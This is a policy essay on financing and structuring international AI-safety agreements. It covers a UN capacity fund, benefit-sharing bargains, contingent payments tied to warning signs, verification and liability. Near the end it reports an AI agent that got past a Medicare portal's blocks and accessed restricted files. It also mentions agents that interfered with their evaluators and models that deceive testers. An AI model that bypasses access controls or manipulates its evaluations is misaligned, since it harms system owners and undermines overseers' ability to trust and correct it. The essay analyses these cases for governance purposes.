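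In the 1990s, Russia was short of money and had no use for many of the weapons the United States paid it to dismantle. Once Russia was richer and relations had soured, it let the main agreement governing this aid expire in 2013 and ended most of the remaining cooperation on nuclear security in 2014. China today is not short of money, and it has uses for its frontier models. The closest equivalent in AI would be help with protecting dangerous models from theft. This would make both countries safer without requiring either to stop developing AI, but a government will hesitate to let its main rival set up security for its models.

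### Money for access and money for safety

Most of the money now on offer to poorer countries is for using AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", and the Secretary-General set out the details in the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and concentrate on countries with almost no AI capacity. Over two to four years it would help a group of them acquire basic skills, computing power, data, models and a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

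UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for the full $3 billion in New Delhi in February 2026 (Anews). In a speech, he called it "less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single tech company" (Daily Tribune, 2026). That is true only of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion, and there are few of them.

The contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and the UN report suggests several ways to add to it:

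- Technology platforms could donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $3 billion would take $6 trillion of transactions.
- Exchanges that trade digital assets could make similar donations.
- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants.
- Creditors could cancel a country's debt if it spent an equivalent amount on AI capacity.
- Donors could sign binding pledges for many years ahead, and the fund could sell bonds against them to get the money at once.

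The UN report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. But passengers have to pay the charge where governments impose it, so it is weak evidence of what companies would give voluntarily. A closer comparison is the Cali Fund, which asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute to nature conservation. Its designers mentioned raising $1 billion a year. By October 2026, about twenty months after the fund opened, three companies had paid a total of $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* A policy researcher told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't.

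The AI fund has made even less progress. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres said only that he "had proposed" it, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Reports from the summit mention no pledges, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. The UN does support a network of 27 centres that help countries build AI capacity, so some of this work is happening without the fund.

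Other donors have moved faster. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion over two years, mostly for AI in health and education, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The United Arab Emirates announced a $1 billion initiative for Africa in November 2025. A year later it was using just over a tenth of the money, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The UAE's export-finance office runs the initiative and can lend directly to governments that buy from Emirati companies, so it also helps Emirati exporters.

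| Source of money | Amount | What it would mainly pay for | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed UN fund | $1–3 billion at first | Skills, data, computing power, strategies | Possibly meet targets for AI capacity |
| Emirati initiative for Africa | $1 billion | AI projects and infrastructure | Buy from Emirati companies |
| Gates Foundation | $1 billion over two years | Health, education, farming, local languages | Use it for the agreed project |

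None of these payments requires a country to accept inspections, report incidents or secure its data centres. They can still be worthwhile, since a clinic in Rwanda doesn't need a security reason to use a good diagnostic tool. But a government that counts this money as its contribution to AI safety isn't paying for any of those safety measures.

Money meant to give countries access to AI can also pay for some safety work. Guterres told the Barbados summit that AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Local testers could find failures that developers in California or Beijing would miss. If 50 countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get $60 million. A fifth of that, $12 million, is more than Congress allowed the American testing institute in 2024.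 The UN fund could reserve that fifth for testing and release some of the rest only when a country had a working system for reporting incidents.

### Benefit sharing as a bargain

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to bring the economic and social gains from AI to more countries, and sooner. Most of its lead authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The paper distinguishes three things a country can share: the resources for developing AI, such as chips and data; the use of finished systems; and the money AI earns.

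People support benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want poorer countries to grow faster, while others want those countries to be able to develop and regulate AI for themselves. A frontier state may want customers, allies, or other countries' participation in safety rules. These aims can conflict. If a frontier state makes access depend on using its own cloud services, it gains customers, but the recipient becomes less able to build an independent industry.

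*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe, proposes a coalition, led by the United States and its allies, that would combine sharing the benefits of AI with safety rules. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules, for example by restricting their supply of advanced chips. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

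A coalition that included the few countries able to make advanced chips and the machines that produce them could withhold both from non-members. That might persuade many adopter states to accept safety rules. It would do less to ease the rivalry with China unless China joined too, and the restrictions could give China another reason to build its own supply.

For a bargain of this kind to buy safety, four premises have to be true:

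1. The recipient values the benefit more than the freedom to develop AI as it likes.
2. The giver can make delivery depend on safe behaviour.
3. The recipient believes that the benefit will arrive and continue.
4. The shared technology does not itself add as much risk as the agreement removes.

### What the recipient gives up

The first premise is easiest to satisfy for a country that could not build frontier models anyway. But Leader gains little safety by paying that country not to build them. Leader should instead pay Adopter for something Adopter can provide, such as inspections or the security of the models it hosts.

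Challenger gives up far more if Leader asks it to leave the race altogether. Winning is worth 100, and both countries agree that Challenger has a 40 per cent chance, so it would lose an expected value of 40 by leaving. The joint programme is worth 15 to Challenger, so it would need a payment of at least 25. Leader would gain 20 from greater safety and 40 from a better chance of winning. After paying 24 for the programme, it could offer Challenger up to 36, so a payment of 30 would leave both better off.

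If Challenger thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, it will want at least 45 and the deal will fail. Challenger may also refuse any payment Leader can afford if it sees AI as essential to its independence. Frontier models may determine which country is militarily stronger, and a share of Leader's profits would be poor compensation for being the weaker one.

The benefit may also be worth less than the giver thinks, because markets spread AI without any agreement. Dennis and colleagues noted that by January 2025 most countries had access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Leader could make its offer more valuable by denying its models to non-members, as the US government briefly did to all foreigners in June 2026. Denying access would cost Leader's companies sales and anger the countries it hoped to attract, and it would fail wherever another supplier offered a similar model without conditions.

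### Conditions and promises

Whether the giver can enforce a condition depends on what it shares.

| What a country receives | Can the giver stop it later? | What the recipient keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, at once | Only the work it has already done |
| Yearly payments | Yes, from the next payment | What it has bought |
| Chips in its own data centre | Usually only future deliveries | The chips, until they are out of date |
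| A downloaded model | No | The model |
| Training for its engineers | Only future courses | The skills, if the engineers stay |

A benefit works better as an incentive when it is easier to cut off, but the recipient can then rely on it less. If Adopter's hospitals run on Leader's model, Leader can threaten to cut off access over a trade dispute unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues warned of this kind of coercion. They also pointed out that a broken promise can leave a recipient worse off than no promise, because the recipient may have neglected its own industry while waiting.

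Leader may find it hard to carry out its threat. If Adopter turns away an inspector, cutting off Adopter's hospitals would punish patients for their government's decision. Leader could more believably threaten to withhold the next model while leaving existing services running, but a milder penalty will deter fewer violations.

Recipients have good reasons to doubt donors' promises. Barack Obama pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. His administration paid $1 billion, and the Trump administration refused to pay the rest. The Biden administration later paid another $1 billion and promised more, but in 2025 Trump cancelled the $4 billion still outstanding. Developing countries hold half the seats on the fund's board, but their votes could not make the United States pay.

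A broken promise can be far worse when the recipient has given up something it can't get back. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up its nuclear weapons. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. A country that dismantled its AI industry in return for a promise of access would take a similar risk, especially if the other side could become much stronger in the meantime.

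Paying in stages limits how much either country can lose if the other cheats. Suppose Leader owes Adopter 7 a year for admitting inspectors. If Leader pays half at the start of the year and half at the end, neither can cheat the other of more than 3.5 before the other notices and stops cooperating. This works only while each still needs the other. If Leader wins the race and no longer cares about inspections, it may skip every later payment.

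A third party can hold the money in the meantime. The UN report describes how donors to Gavi, an international vaccine organisation, make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank helps to sell bonds backed by these pledges, and Gavi receives the money immediately. An AI fund could raise money this way and release it to each country in instalments as it met its safety duties. Recipients could count on the money being there, and the fund could still stop paying a country that broke the rules.

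This arrangement works better for money than for access to a model, since only the developer can provide its newest system. Shared infrastructure may reduce that dependence on the developer. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most advanced AI, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A foreign company could close an account more easily than it could switch off a pool that several countries owned. The owners would still need foreign suppliers to replace chips that wore out or became obsolete.

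Giving recipients a vote on how a fund is run can protect them from unfair conditions, though it can't ensure that donors contribute. The UN proposal would put recipients' representatives on a steering committee with donors and UN bodies, but it doesn't specify voting rules. Requiring separate majorities of donors and recipients, as the ozone fund does, would protect recipients better.

### Added risk and threats for pay

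"Atoms for Peace" is a model for sharing technology, but it also shows that recipients can misuse what they are given. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises peaceful technology and carries the same risk, although it adds inspections. Chips are at least as versatile as reactors, because the same data centre can forecast crops and train a model for cyberattacks on the same day.

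Sharing technology can also speed up a race. Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which shared technology brings a lagging state closer to the leader. The lagging state may then enter a race it would otherwise have considered hopeless. Money has a similar but weaker effect if the recipient spends it on chips.

Countries that offer benefits can choose safer things to share. They could offer access to a model over the internet and watch for misuse, or supply a narrow system that detects disease outbreaks. Tools that find and repair weaknesses in software would also protect the country sharing them, since attacks on one country's computers often spread to others. Some of these tools also help attackers, however. Dennis and colleagues compare such sharing to the American practice of giving other governments, including China's, data that helps satellites avoid collisions.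 The safest benefits may be too small to persuade a country with serious ambitions in AI, and larger offers will usually need closer monitoring.

Payments can also encourage the behaviour they are supposed to stop. Factories that make a common refrigerant also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol they could earn carbon credits for destroying it, and the credits were worth many times what the destruction cost. This gave the owners a reason to make more of the gas, and researchers found signs that some did. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013.

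A government could do the same with AI. If Leader pays 10 to any country that closes a large training project, and starting one costs 4, Adopter can make 6 by opening a project it never wanted and then closing it. Leader could guard against this by borrowing from the ozone fund's rules and paying only for proven costs at facilities that existed before a fixed date. That would exclude some countries that had honestly planned to build later, so they may need other help.

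Threats are harder to handle when the country making them already has something dangerous. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The freeze held for about eight years. But oil deliveries ran late, nobody finished the reactors, and North Korea secretly worked on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The agreement collapsed after the United States confronted North Korea about the enrichment in 2002. The payments usefully delayed North Korea's plutonium production, but each side came to believe the other had cheated.

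Adopter states can also set their own conditions, because AI companies want customers there. At the Barbados summit, Emmanuel Macron argued in a video message that agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security should be a condition of market access. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. The Barbadian Prime Minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a supplier's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale".

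Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer would lose little by refusing its terms. If Adopter and its neighbours together have 30 per cent of a developer's customers, the developer will probably listen. The countries would all have to keep to the same terms, since any one of them could gain by offering the developer easier ones.

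## Payments and duties that depend on what happens

When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about its prospects, they sometimes settle on a low price now and a further payment if sales reach a target. The seller expects to receive the further payment, and the buyer doubts it will have to pay. Countries that disagree about the danger of AI can make a similar deal, in which each promises more in the event it thinks unlikely. A contingent commitment is a promise to pay or act only if a stated, observable event, called the trigger, occurs.

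### A bet between Leader and Challenger

Challenger again sincerely doubts the danger and values the joint programme at 3 instead of 15. Under a fixed deal that gives all three countries an equal gain, Leader pays 18.67, Challenger 1.67 and Adopter 3.67.

Under a contingent deal, Challenger pays nothing now but promises to pay Leader 14 if an agreed warning sign appears during the year. The sign might be an AI system copying itself to a computer its developer doesn't control. Leader pays 20.33 now and Adopter still pays 3.67, which together provide the 24 the programme needs.

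| | Fixed deal | Contingent deal, no sign | Contingent deal, sign appears | What the country expects to pay under the contingent deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 18.67 | 20.33 | 6.33 | 13.33 |
| Challenger | 1.67 | 0 | 14 | 1.40 |
| Adopter | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 | 3.67 |

Challenger gives the sign a 10 per cent chance, so it expects to pay 1.4. Leader gives it a 50 per cent chance, so it expects to get 7 back. By their own beliefs, both gain more than under the fixed deal, with Leader's expected gain rising from 1.33 to 6.67 and Challenger's from 1.33 to 1.6.

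Leader gets most of the improvement because 14 is close to the most that Challenger would promise. Any figure between about 3.3 and 16.7 would leave both countries better off than under the fixed deal. At 5.56, each would gain 1.11.

The bet doesn't make anyone safer by itself. If the true chance of the sign is 30 per cent, Challenger will pay 4.2 on average, and whatever one country gains from the bet the other loses. But a bet can save a programme that the countries would otherwise drop. If Adopter is sceptical too and values the programme at 1, the three countries together value it at exactly what it costs, and a fixed deal leaves no surplus. Suppose Leader pays the full 24 and Challenger promises to pay Leader 14 if the sign appears. Leader then expects a net cost of 17, which leaves it a gain of 3, while Challenger expects a gain of 1.6 and Adopter gains 1. The two rivals also have less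 reason to delay in the hope of persuading each other, since who pays will depend on the evidence.

Contingent terms can help expose a bluff. If Challenger secretly gives the sign a 50 per cent chance, it expects to pay 7 under the contingent deal and only 1.67 under the fixed one, so it will ask for the fixed one. Asking for the fixed deal doesn't prove that Challenger is bluffing, because a sincere sceptic might also prefer it if they distrust whoever judges the sign or dislike the risk of a large bill.

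This arrangement requires the countries to disagree about something they will both be able to observe. Challenger might agree with Leader about how often AI systems will copy themselves, but consider the copying harmless. It would then refuse, because it would expect to pay 7 for a programme worth 3 to it.

### How the deal can fail

Once the sign appears, Challenger owes 14 for a programme that Leader has already funded, and it may refuse to pay. Leader still prefers the contingent deal as long as it thinks Challenger is at least 24 per cent likely to pay, but a government that intends to default can promise any amount.

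Leader could threaten to end the programme. If the sign has convinced Challenger of the danger, the programme is now worth 15 a year to it, and it would rather pay 14 than lose the programme. However, the threat is weak because Leader and Adopter together value the programme at 25 and would do better to continue without Challenger. It would be safer to have Challenger deposit 14 with a development bank at the start of each year and get it back with interest if no sign appeared. A sincere sceptic expects to get the money back nine times out of ten, although its finance ministry may still object to locking it up.

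Both countries also have reasons to be dishonest about the sign. Challenger saves 14 by hiding a sign that appears in its laboratories. Leader collects 14 if the sign appears, so it may exaggerate an incident in its laboratories or do too little to prevent one. They may also disagree about what counts as the sign. If the agreement covers a model that copies itself "without authorisation", a developer can claim that an engineer gave the model general permission to use outside computers.

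The sign may also come too late. In this deal, the programme runs from the first day and only Challenger's payment is delayed until the sign appears, so a late sign costs Leader money but doesn't reduce safety. Postponing the safety work itself is much riskier. If inspectors need two years to prepare and start only when the sign appears, one year before the catastrophe, they will be ready a year too late to help prevent it.

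### Two proposals for AI triggers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent proposals for AI treaties and recommended a "conditional AI safety treaty" with two triggers. First, a developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit to audits. National AI safety institutes would set and revise that amount. During development, the institutes or other public bodies would test the model with access to its inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Second, if the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure development paused.

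Computing power is relatively easy to measure, but the thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any fixed threshold goes out of date, so one proposal would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and other researchers suggested every couple of months.

The audit result is closer to the danger but harder to judge. Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argued that a model that fails a test of dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be little help to someone trying to make a weapon. Righetti suggested starting with the evidence that would persuade policymakers,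 such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon, and working backwards to a practical test.

The proposed treaty does not clearly cover inconclusive results. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable. If the evidence is too weak to support either conclusion, the developer's position is unclear.

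A safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country, so Scholefield and colleagues expected institutes to recognise one another's results. Challenger's institute would then decide whether Challenger's own companies had to stop.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposed a pact for countries that agree on little except avoiding catastrophe. Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. She wants Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on early warning signs, which could include:

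- rapid growth in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate tests
- sharp progress toward dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual increases in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

If Wagman's signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching too fast for safeguards to keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause before it arrived. This makes a late warning less likely, but almost all of her signs are matters of degree. She notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident had already tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If any such attempt counted, the slowdown or pause would begin the day the countries signed. Negotiators would have to agree on a threshold, such as AI doing half of a company's research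 without supervision, and on how to measure it.

In an earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), Wagman recommended that independent panels of public and private experts judge whether companies and states meet agreed criteria. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs. Her model is the FATF. It cannot fine countries, but it publishes lists of those with weak controls, and banks then treat them more warily. The FATF has never listed the United States or China, so this pressure would probably work better on Adopter than on the frontier states.

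| Trigger | What it measures | Who judges it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues: computing threshold | Computing power used in training | AI safety institutes | Audits |
| Scholefield and colleagues: audit result | Whether the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes | States pause the model's development |
| Wagman: warning signs | How fast dangerous abilities are approaching | Expert panels, in her May article | Specified development steps slow or pause |
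| The invented deal | Whether the agreed sign has appeared | A neutral third party, if the countries can agree on one | Challenger pays Leader 14 |

Other proposals would apply triggers later. Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, argue in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. The 22 leaders who called in September for control of frontier models also mentioned such thresholds.

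A sceptical country expects to lose little by promising a pause, just as it does by promising a payment, because it thinks the sign is unlikely to appear. If Challenger would lose 20 from a pause and thinks the sign has a 10 per cent chance of appearing, its expected loss from the promise is only 2. But once the sign appears, Challenger has to bear the full loss of 20, and it may suspect that Leader is still training in secret. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore postpone red lines and release restrictions until the two countries had gradually built some trust, and they oppose trading concessions in the meantime. Wagman thinks a pact can come before trust if each side has enough confidence that the other is also holding back. Her approach is faster, but it depends more on verification.

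### What verification has to show

A government can check a promise only if the wording makes clear what would break it. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which states that each company "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (2026) objects that nobody can prove a breach of "should". Its writer negotiated binding agreements with companies for the US government's foreign investment committee, whose agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable.

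To verify a contingent commitment, countries have to check whether the trigger occurred and whether the country that made the commitment then kept it. They also need to know how often the monitors make mistakes. Suppose the monitors catch 90 per cent of real signs but raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of years without a sign. Challenger now expects an alarm in 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5 per cent of years. Its expected payment rises from 1.4 to 1.89, so it would rather pay the fixed 1.67.

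Challenger would expect one in three alarms to be false, while Leader would expect about one in 19. Leader may therefore see little need for the better monitors that Challenger demands. The two countries could keep the same monitors and reduce the payment from 14 to 12, which would lower Challenger's expected cost to 1.62.

The easiest methods to use don't reveal the most important signs. Scholefield and colleagues ranked customs and financial records as the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and monitoring devices built into chips. Records and satellites can reveal a large data centre, but they can't show whether a model inside it has begun to deceive its testers. Outsiders need access to the model or honest reports from its developer to learn that. The head of Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside frontier companies. Wagman thinks they could help,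 but points out that they don't tell Beijing whether an American laboratory is continuing in secret.

After a pause begins, inspectors also have to confirm that training has stopped, although the same chips may still be running existing models for customers. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and wants detection to be likely enough, and penalties large enough, that countries choose to comply. If secret training is worth 10 to Challenger and it would lose 40 if discovered, inspectors need to catch it more than a quarter of the time to deter it. If Challenger believed that secret training would win it the race, worth 100, even certain detection would not deter it at that penalty.

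### Matching pledges and review clauses

A matching pledge is a promise to pay if another country pays, whereas a contingent commitment like Challenger's depends on an event that perhaps nobody wants. When Leader and Challenger agree about the danger, Leader can promise to pay 14 if Challenger pays 10. The programme is worth 20 to Leader and 15 to Challenger, so both gain, and neither risks paying alone. Treaties often work this way. The Paris Agreement took effect only after at least 55 countries that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined.

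Matching helps much less when the countries disagree about the risk. If they can buy the programme in small, equally useful pieces, each unit of spending is worth 3/24, or 0.125, to a sceptical Challenger. Leader would have to add 7 for every 1 that Challenger paid for Challenger to break even. To raise 24 this way, Leader would have to pay 21 for a programme worth 20 to it.

A review clause reopens the shares on a fixed date, whatever has happened. The countries don't have to define a warning sign or argue about whether it has appeared. But the clause guarantees only another negotiation. Suppose the review is due after three years, and a sign at the end of the first year persuades Challenger that the danger is real. Under equal gain, Leader would now pay 14.67 a year and Challenger 9.67. Instead, Leader keeps paying 18.67 for two more years and loses 8 compared with an immediate change.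 Challenger may also keep claiming to doubt the danger at the review so that its bill stays low.

The countries could use all three. Leader's and Challenger's first payments could depend on each other, Challenger could promise 14 if the sign appeared, and a review every three years could update the definition of the sign. They would have to agree that the old terms continue if a review fails. Otherwise, a country that expected the sign soon could use the review to escape its promise.

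### Liability after harm

Liability is a contingent commitment, a duty to pay for harm once it happens. Governments have already agreed to such duties for two dangerous technologies, satellites and nuclear power.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made states liable for damage from objects they launch. According to *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, a legal encyclopedia entry, the treaty does not explicitly require fault or even a wrongful act, but it left the exact basis of liability unclear. The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Object* of 1972 filled in the details. It makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove carelessness. One object can have several launching states, because the term covers the state that launches it, the state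 that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility is used.

In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, Cosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million on the search and clean-up but claimed only C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an analysis in the McGill law review, Canada left out what it would have paid for staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. Canada made its claim in March 1979, but talks did not begin for almost a year. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, without expressly admitting liability. *Canada settles with Russia for satellite crash* (Cohen, 1981) gives the settlement as $2.55 million, apparently in American dollars.

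Canada therefore recovered about half its claim and a fifth of its full costs, more than three years after the crash. The origin of the debris was not in doubt, and Canada did not have to prove fault under the convention. But the convention defines damage as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property, and does not expressly mention the cost of searching for debris. Canada argued that radioactive debris had made land unfit for use. The case shows that rival states can settle such a claim, but the amount was too small to show whether they would settle a large one.

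The 1997 Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage spreads part of the cost of a nuclear accident among its members. The country where the accident happens must first make 300 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account) available to victims, which is a little over $400 million. Members pay into a shared fund only after an accident, and only if the damage exceeds that amount. Each then owes 300 SDR per megawatt of its reactors' heat output, and the members divide a further 10 per cent of the sum of those payments mostly by their UN budget shares. Installed capacity therefore determines about ten elevenths of the total. A typical large reactor of 3,000 megawatts adds roughly $1.2 million to its country's share, however well or badly its owners run it.

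An AI fund could base contributions on frontier computing power instead of reactor capacity, and on income instead of UN shares. If the part based on computing power were 100 and the part based on income added 10 per cent, the fund would total 110. Leader would owe 76, Challenger 28.8 and Adopter 5.2. The AI catastrophe in the example would cost the three countries 4,000, so the fund would cover less than 3 per cent of it. The nuclear limits are also low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed ¥10 trillion, more than a hundred times what the convention requires from the country where the accident happens. Japanese law put no limit on what the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pay, but the company could not raise the money without government support.

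### The Australian portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal OpenAI test. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks, according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

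OpenAI told the Australian government that it had noticed the activity in August, but it gave no notice until 10 September, 84 days after the access. It did so by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security problems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's own systems had missed the breach and that Albanese said the investigation would examine why. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that emails and texts later revealed delays and worries within the government as well.

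| Duty | Who would owe it | To whom | How far it was binding or fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of restricted files | OpenAI | The Australian government | Australian law forbids computer intrusion, but a taskforce has to ask whether OpenAI broke it |
| Give prompt notice | OpenAI | The Australian government | It gave notice after 84 days |
| Help with the repair | OpenAI | The Australian government | It said it was providing technical information |
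| Protect and monitor the site | The Australian government | The Australian public | It did not detect the access |
| Compensate for harm by an American company | The US government | The Australian government | No AI treaty creates this duty |

Laws against hacking may be difficult to apply, because they usually require a person to know that the access is unauthorised. OpenAI described its models as having taken "actions we did not intend". The taskforce will also consider whether Australian law is suitable for such cases.

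Reporting laws in the United States might not have helped Australia. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* cites California's requirement to report critical safety incidents and New York's notification deadline of about 72 hours. Under these laws, companies report to state authorities, so a foreign government could still hear late or not at all. An agreement among countries could require notice to the victim within the same 72 hours. Leader and Challenger would need such a rule for their warning sign, because only the developer knew about the incident in the Australian case.

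If AI had a convention like the one for satellites, Australia could make a claim against the United States without proving carelessness. But an agent that reads statistics doesn't injure anyone or damage property, so Australia might recover little or nothing. Canada's method would give it a way to calculate a claim. If an investigation cost A$2 million, and half went on salaries the government would have paid anyway, Australia would claim A$1 million. That payment would reflect how little harm occurred, even though the incident also gave a valuable warning that an agent may ignore a refusal.

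### Whether liability can replace upfront costs

A sceptical Challenger could propose having no joint programme and promise instead to pay for any harm its companies cause. Challenger expects this to cost little, and if it is right, nobody wastes money on inspections. Developers who have to pay for the harm they cause also have a reason to find the cheapest precautions, and they know their own systems better than any inspector. For harms like the Australian breach, this is a reasonable way to avoid some upfront costs, provided victims find out about the harm.

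The first problem with applying the argument to a catastrophe is that the developer may be unable to pay for the full loss. Suppose a developer could spend 24 a year to reduce the chance of the 4,000 catastrophe by 1 percentage point. If it had to pay for the full loss, this precaution would save it an expected 40 a year, so it would take the precaution. But a developer worth only 300 can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it an expected 3 a year and it takes the risk instead. It would need to be worth at least 2,400 for liability alone to make the precaution worthwhile. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

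Governments could require insurance, but the premium is an upfront cost. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 2 per cent, an insurer that covered the whole loss would have to charge at least 80 a year, more than three times the cost of the joint programme. An insurer that shared Challenger's doubts would charge much less, but might be unable to pay the claim.

A government can pay more than a company can. If one of Challenger's developers caused the catastrophe, Challenger would owe 2,000 to Leader and 500 to Adopter, together about 13 per cent of its yearly income, on top of its own loss of 1,500. Challenger could pay over many years, but nobody could easily force it to. It might also deny that its model was responsible. Investigators could trace debris to the satellite Cosmos 954, but they might not be able to tell who was responsible for harm caused by a stolen model that several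 groups had modified.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller harms that come from the same risks as a catastrophe. If there were 50 such incidents for every catastrophe, a charge of 80 for each, which a company worth 300 could pay, would add up to the full 4,000. The company would pay before the catastrophe, while the charge could still change its behaviour. However, someone would have to decide how many small incidents to expect for each catastrophe, which is close to the question Leader and Challenger disagree about. Larger charges would also give developers more reason to hide incidents.

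Money can replace a damaged building, but it can't bring back the dead or restore a government's lost control over AI systems. If nearly everyone died, nobody would be left to pay or collect damages, so a developer that responded only to liability would have no more reason to avoid human extinction than to avoid bankruptcy.
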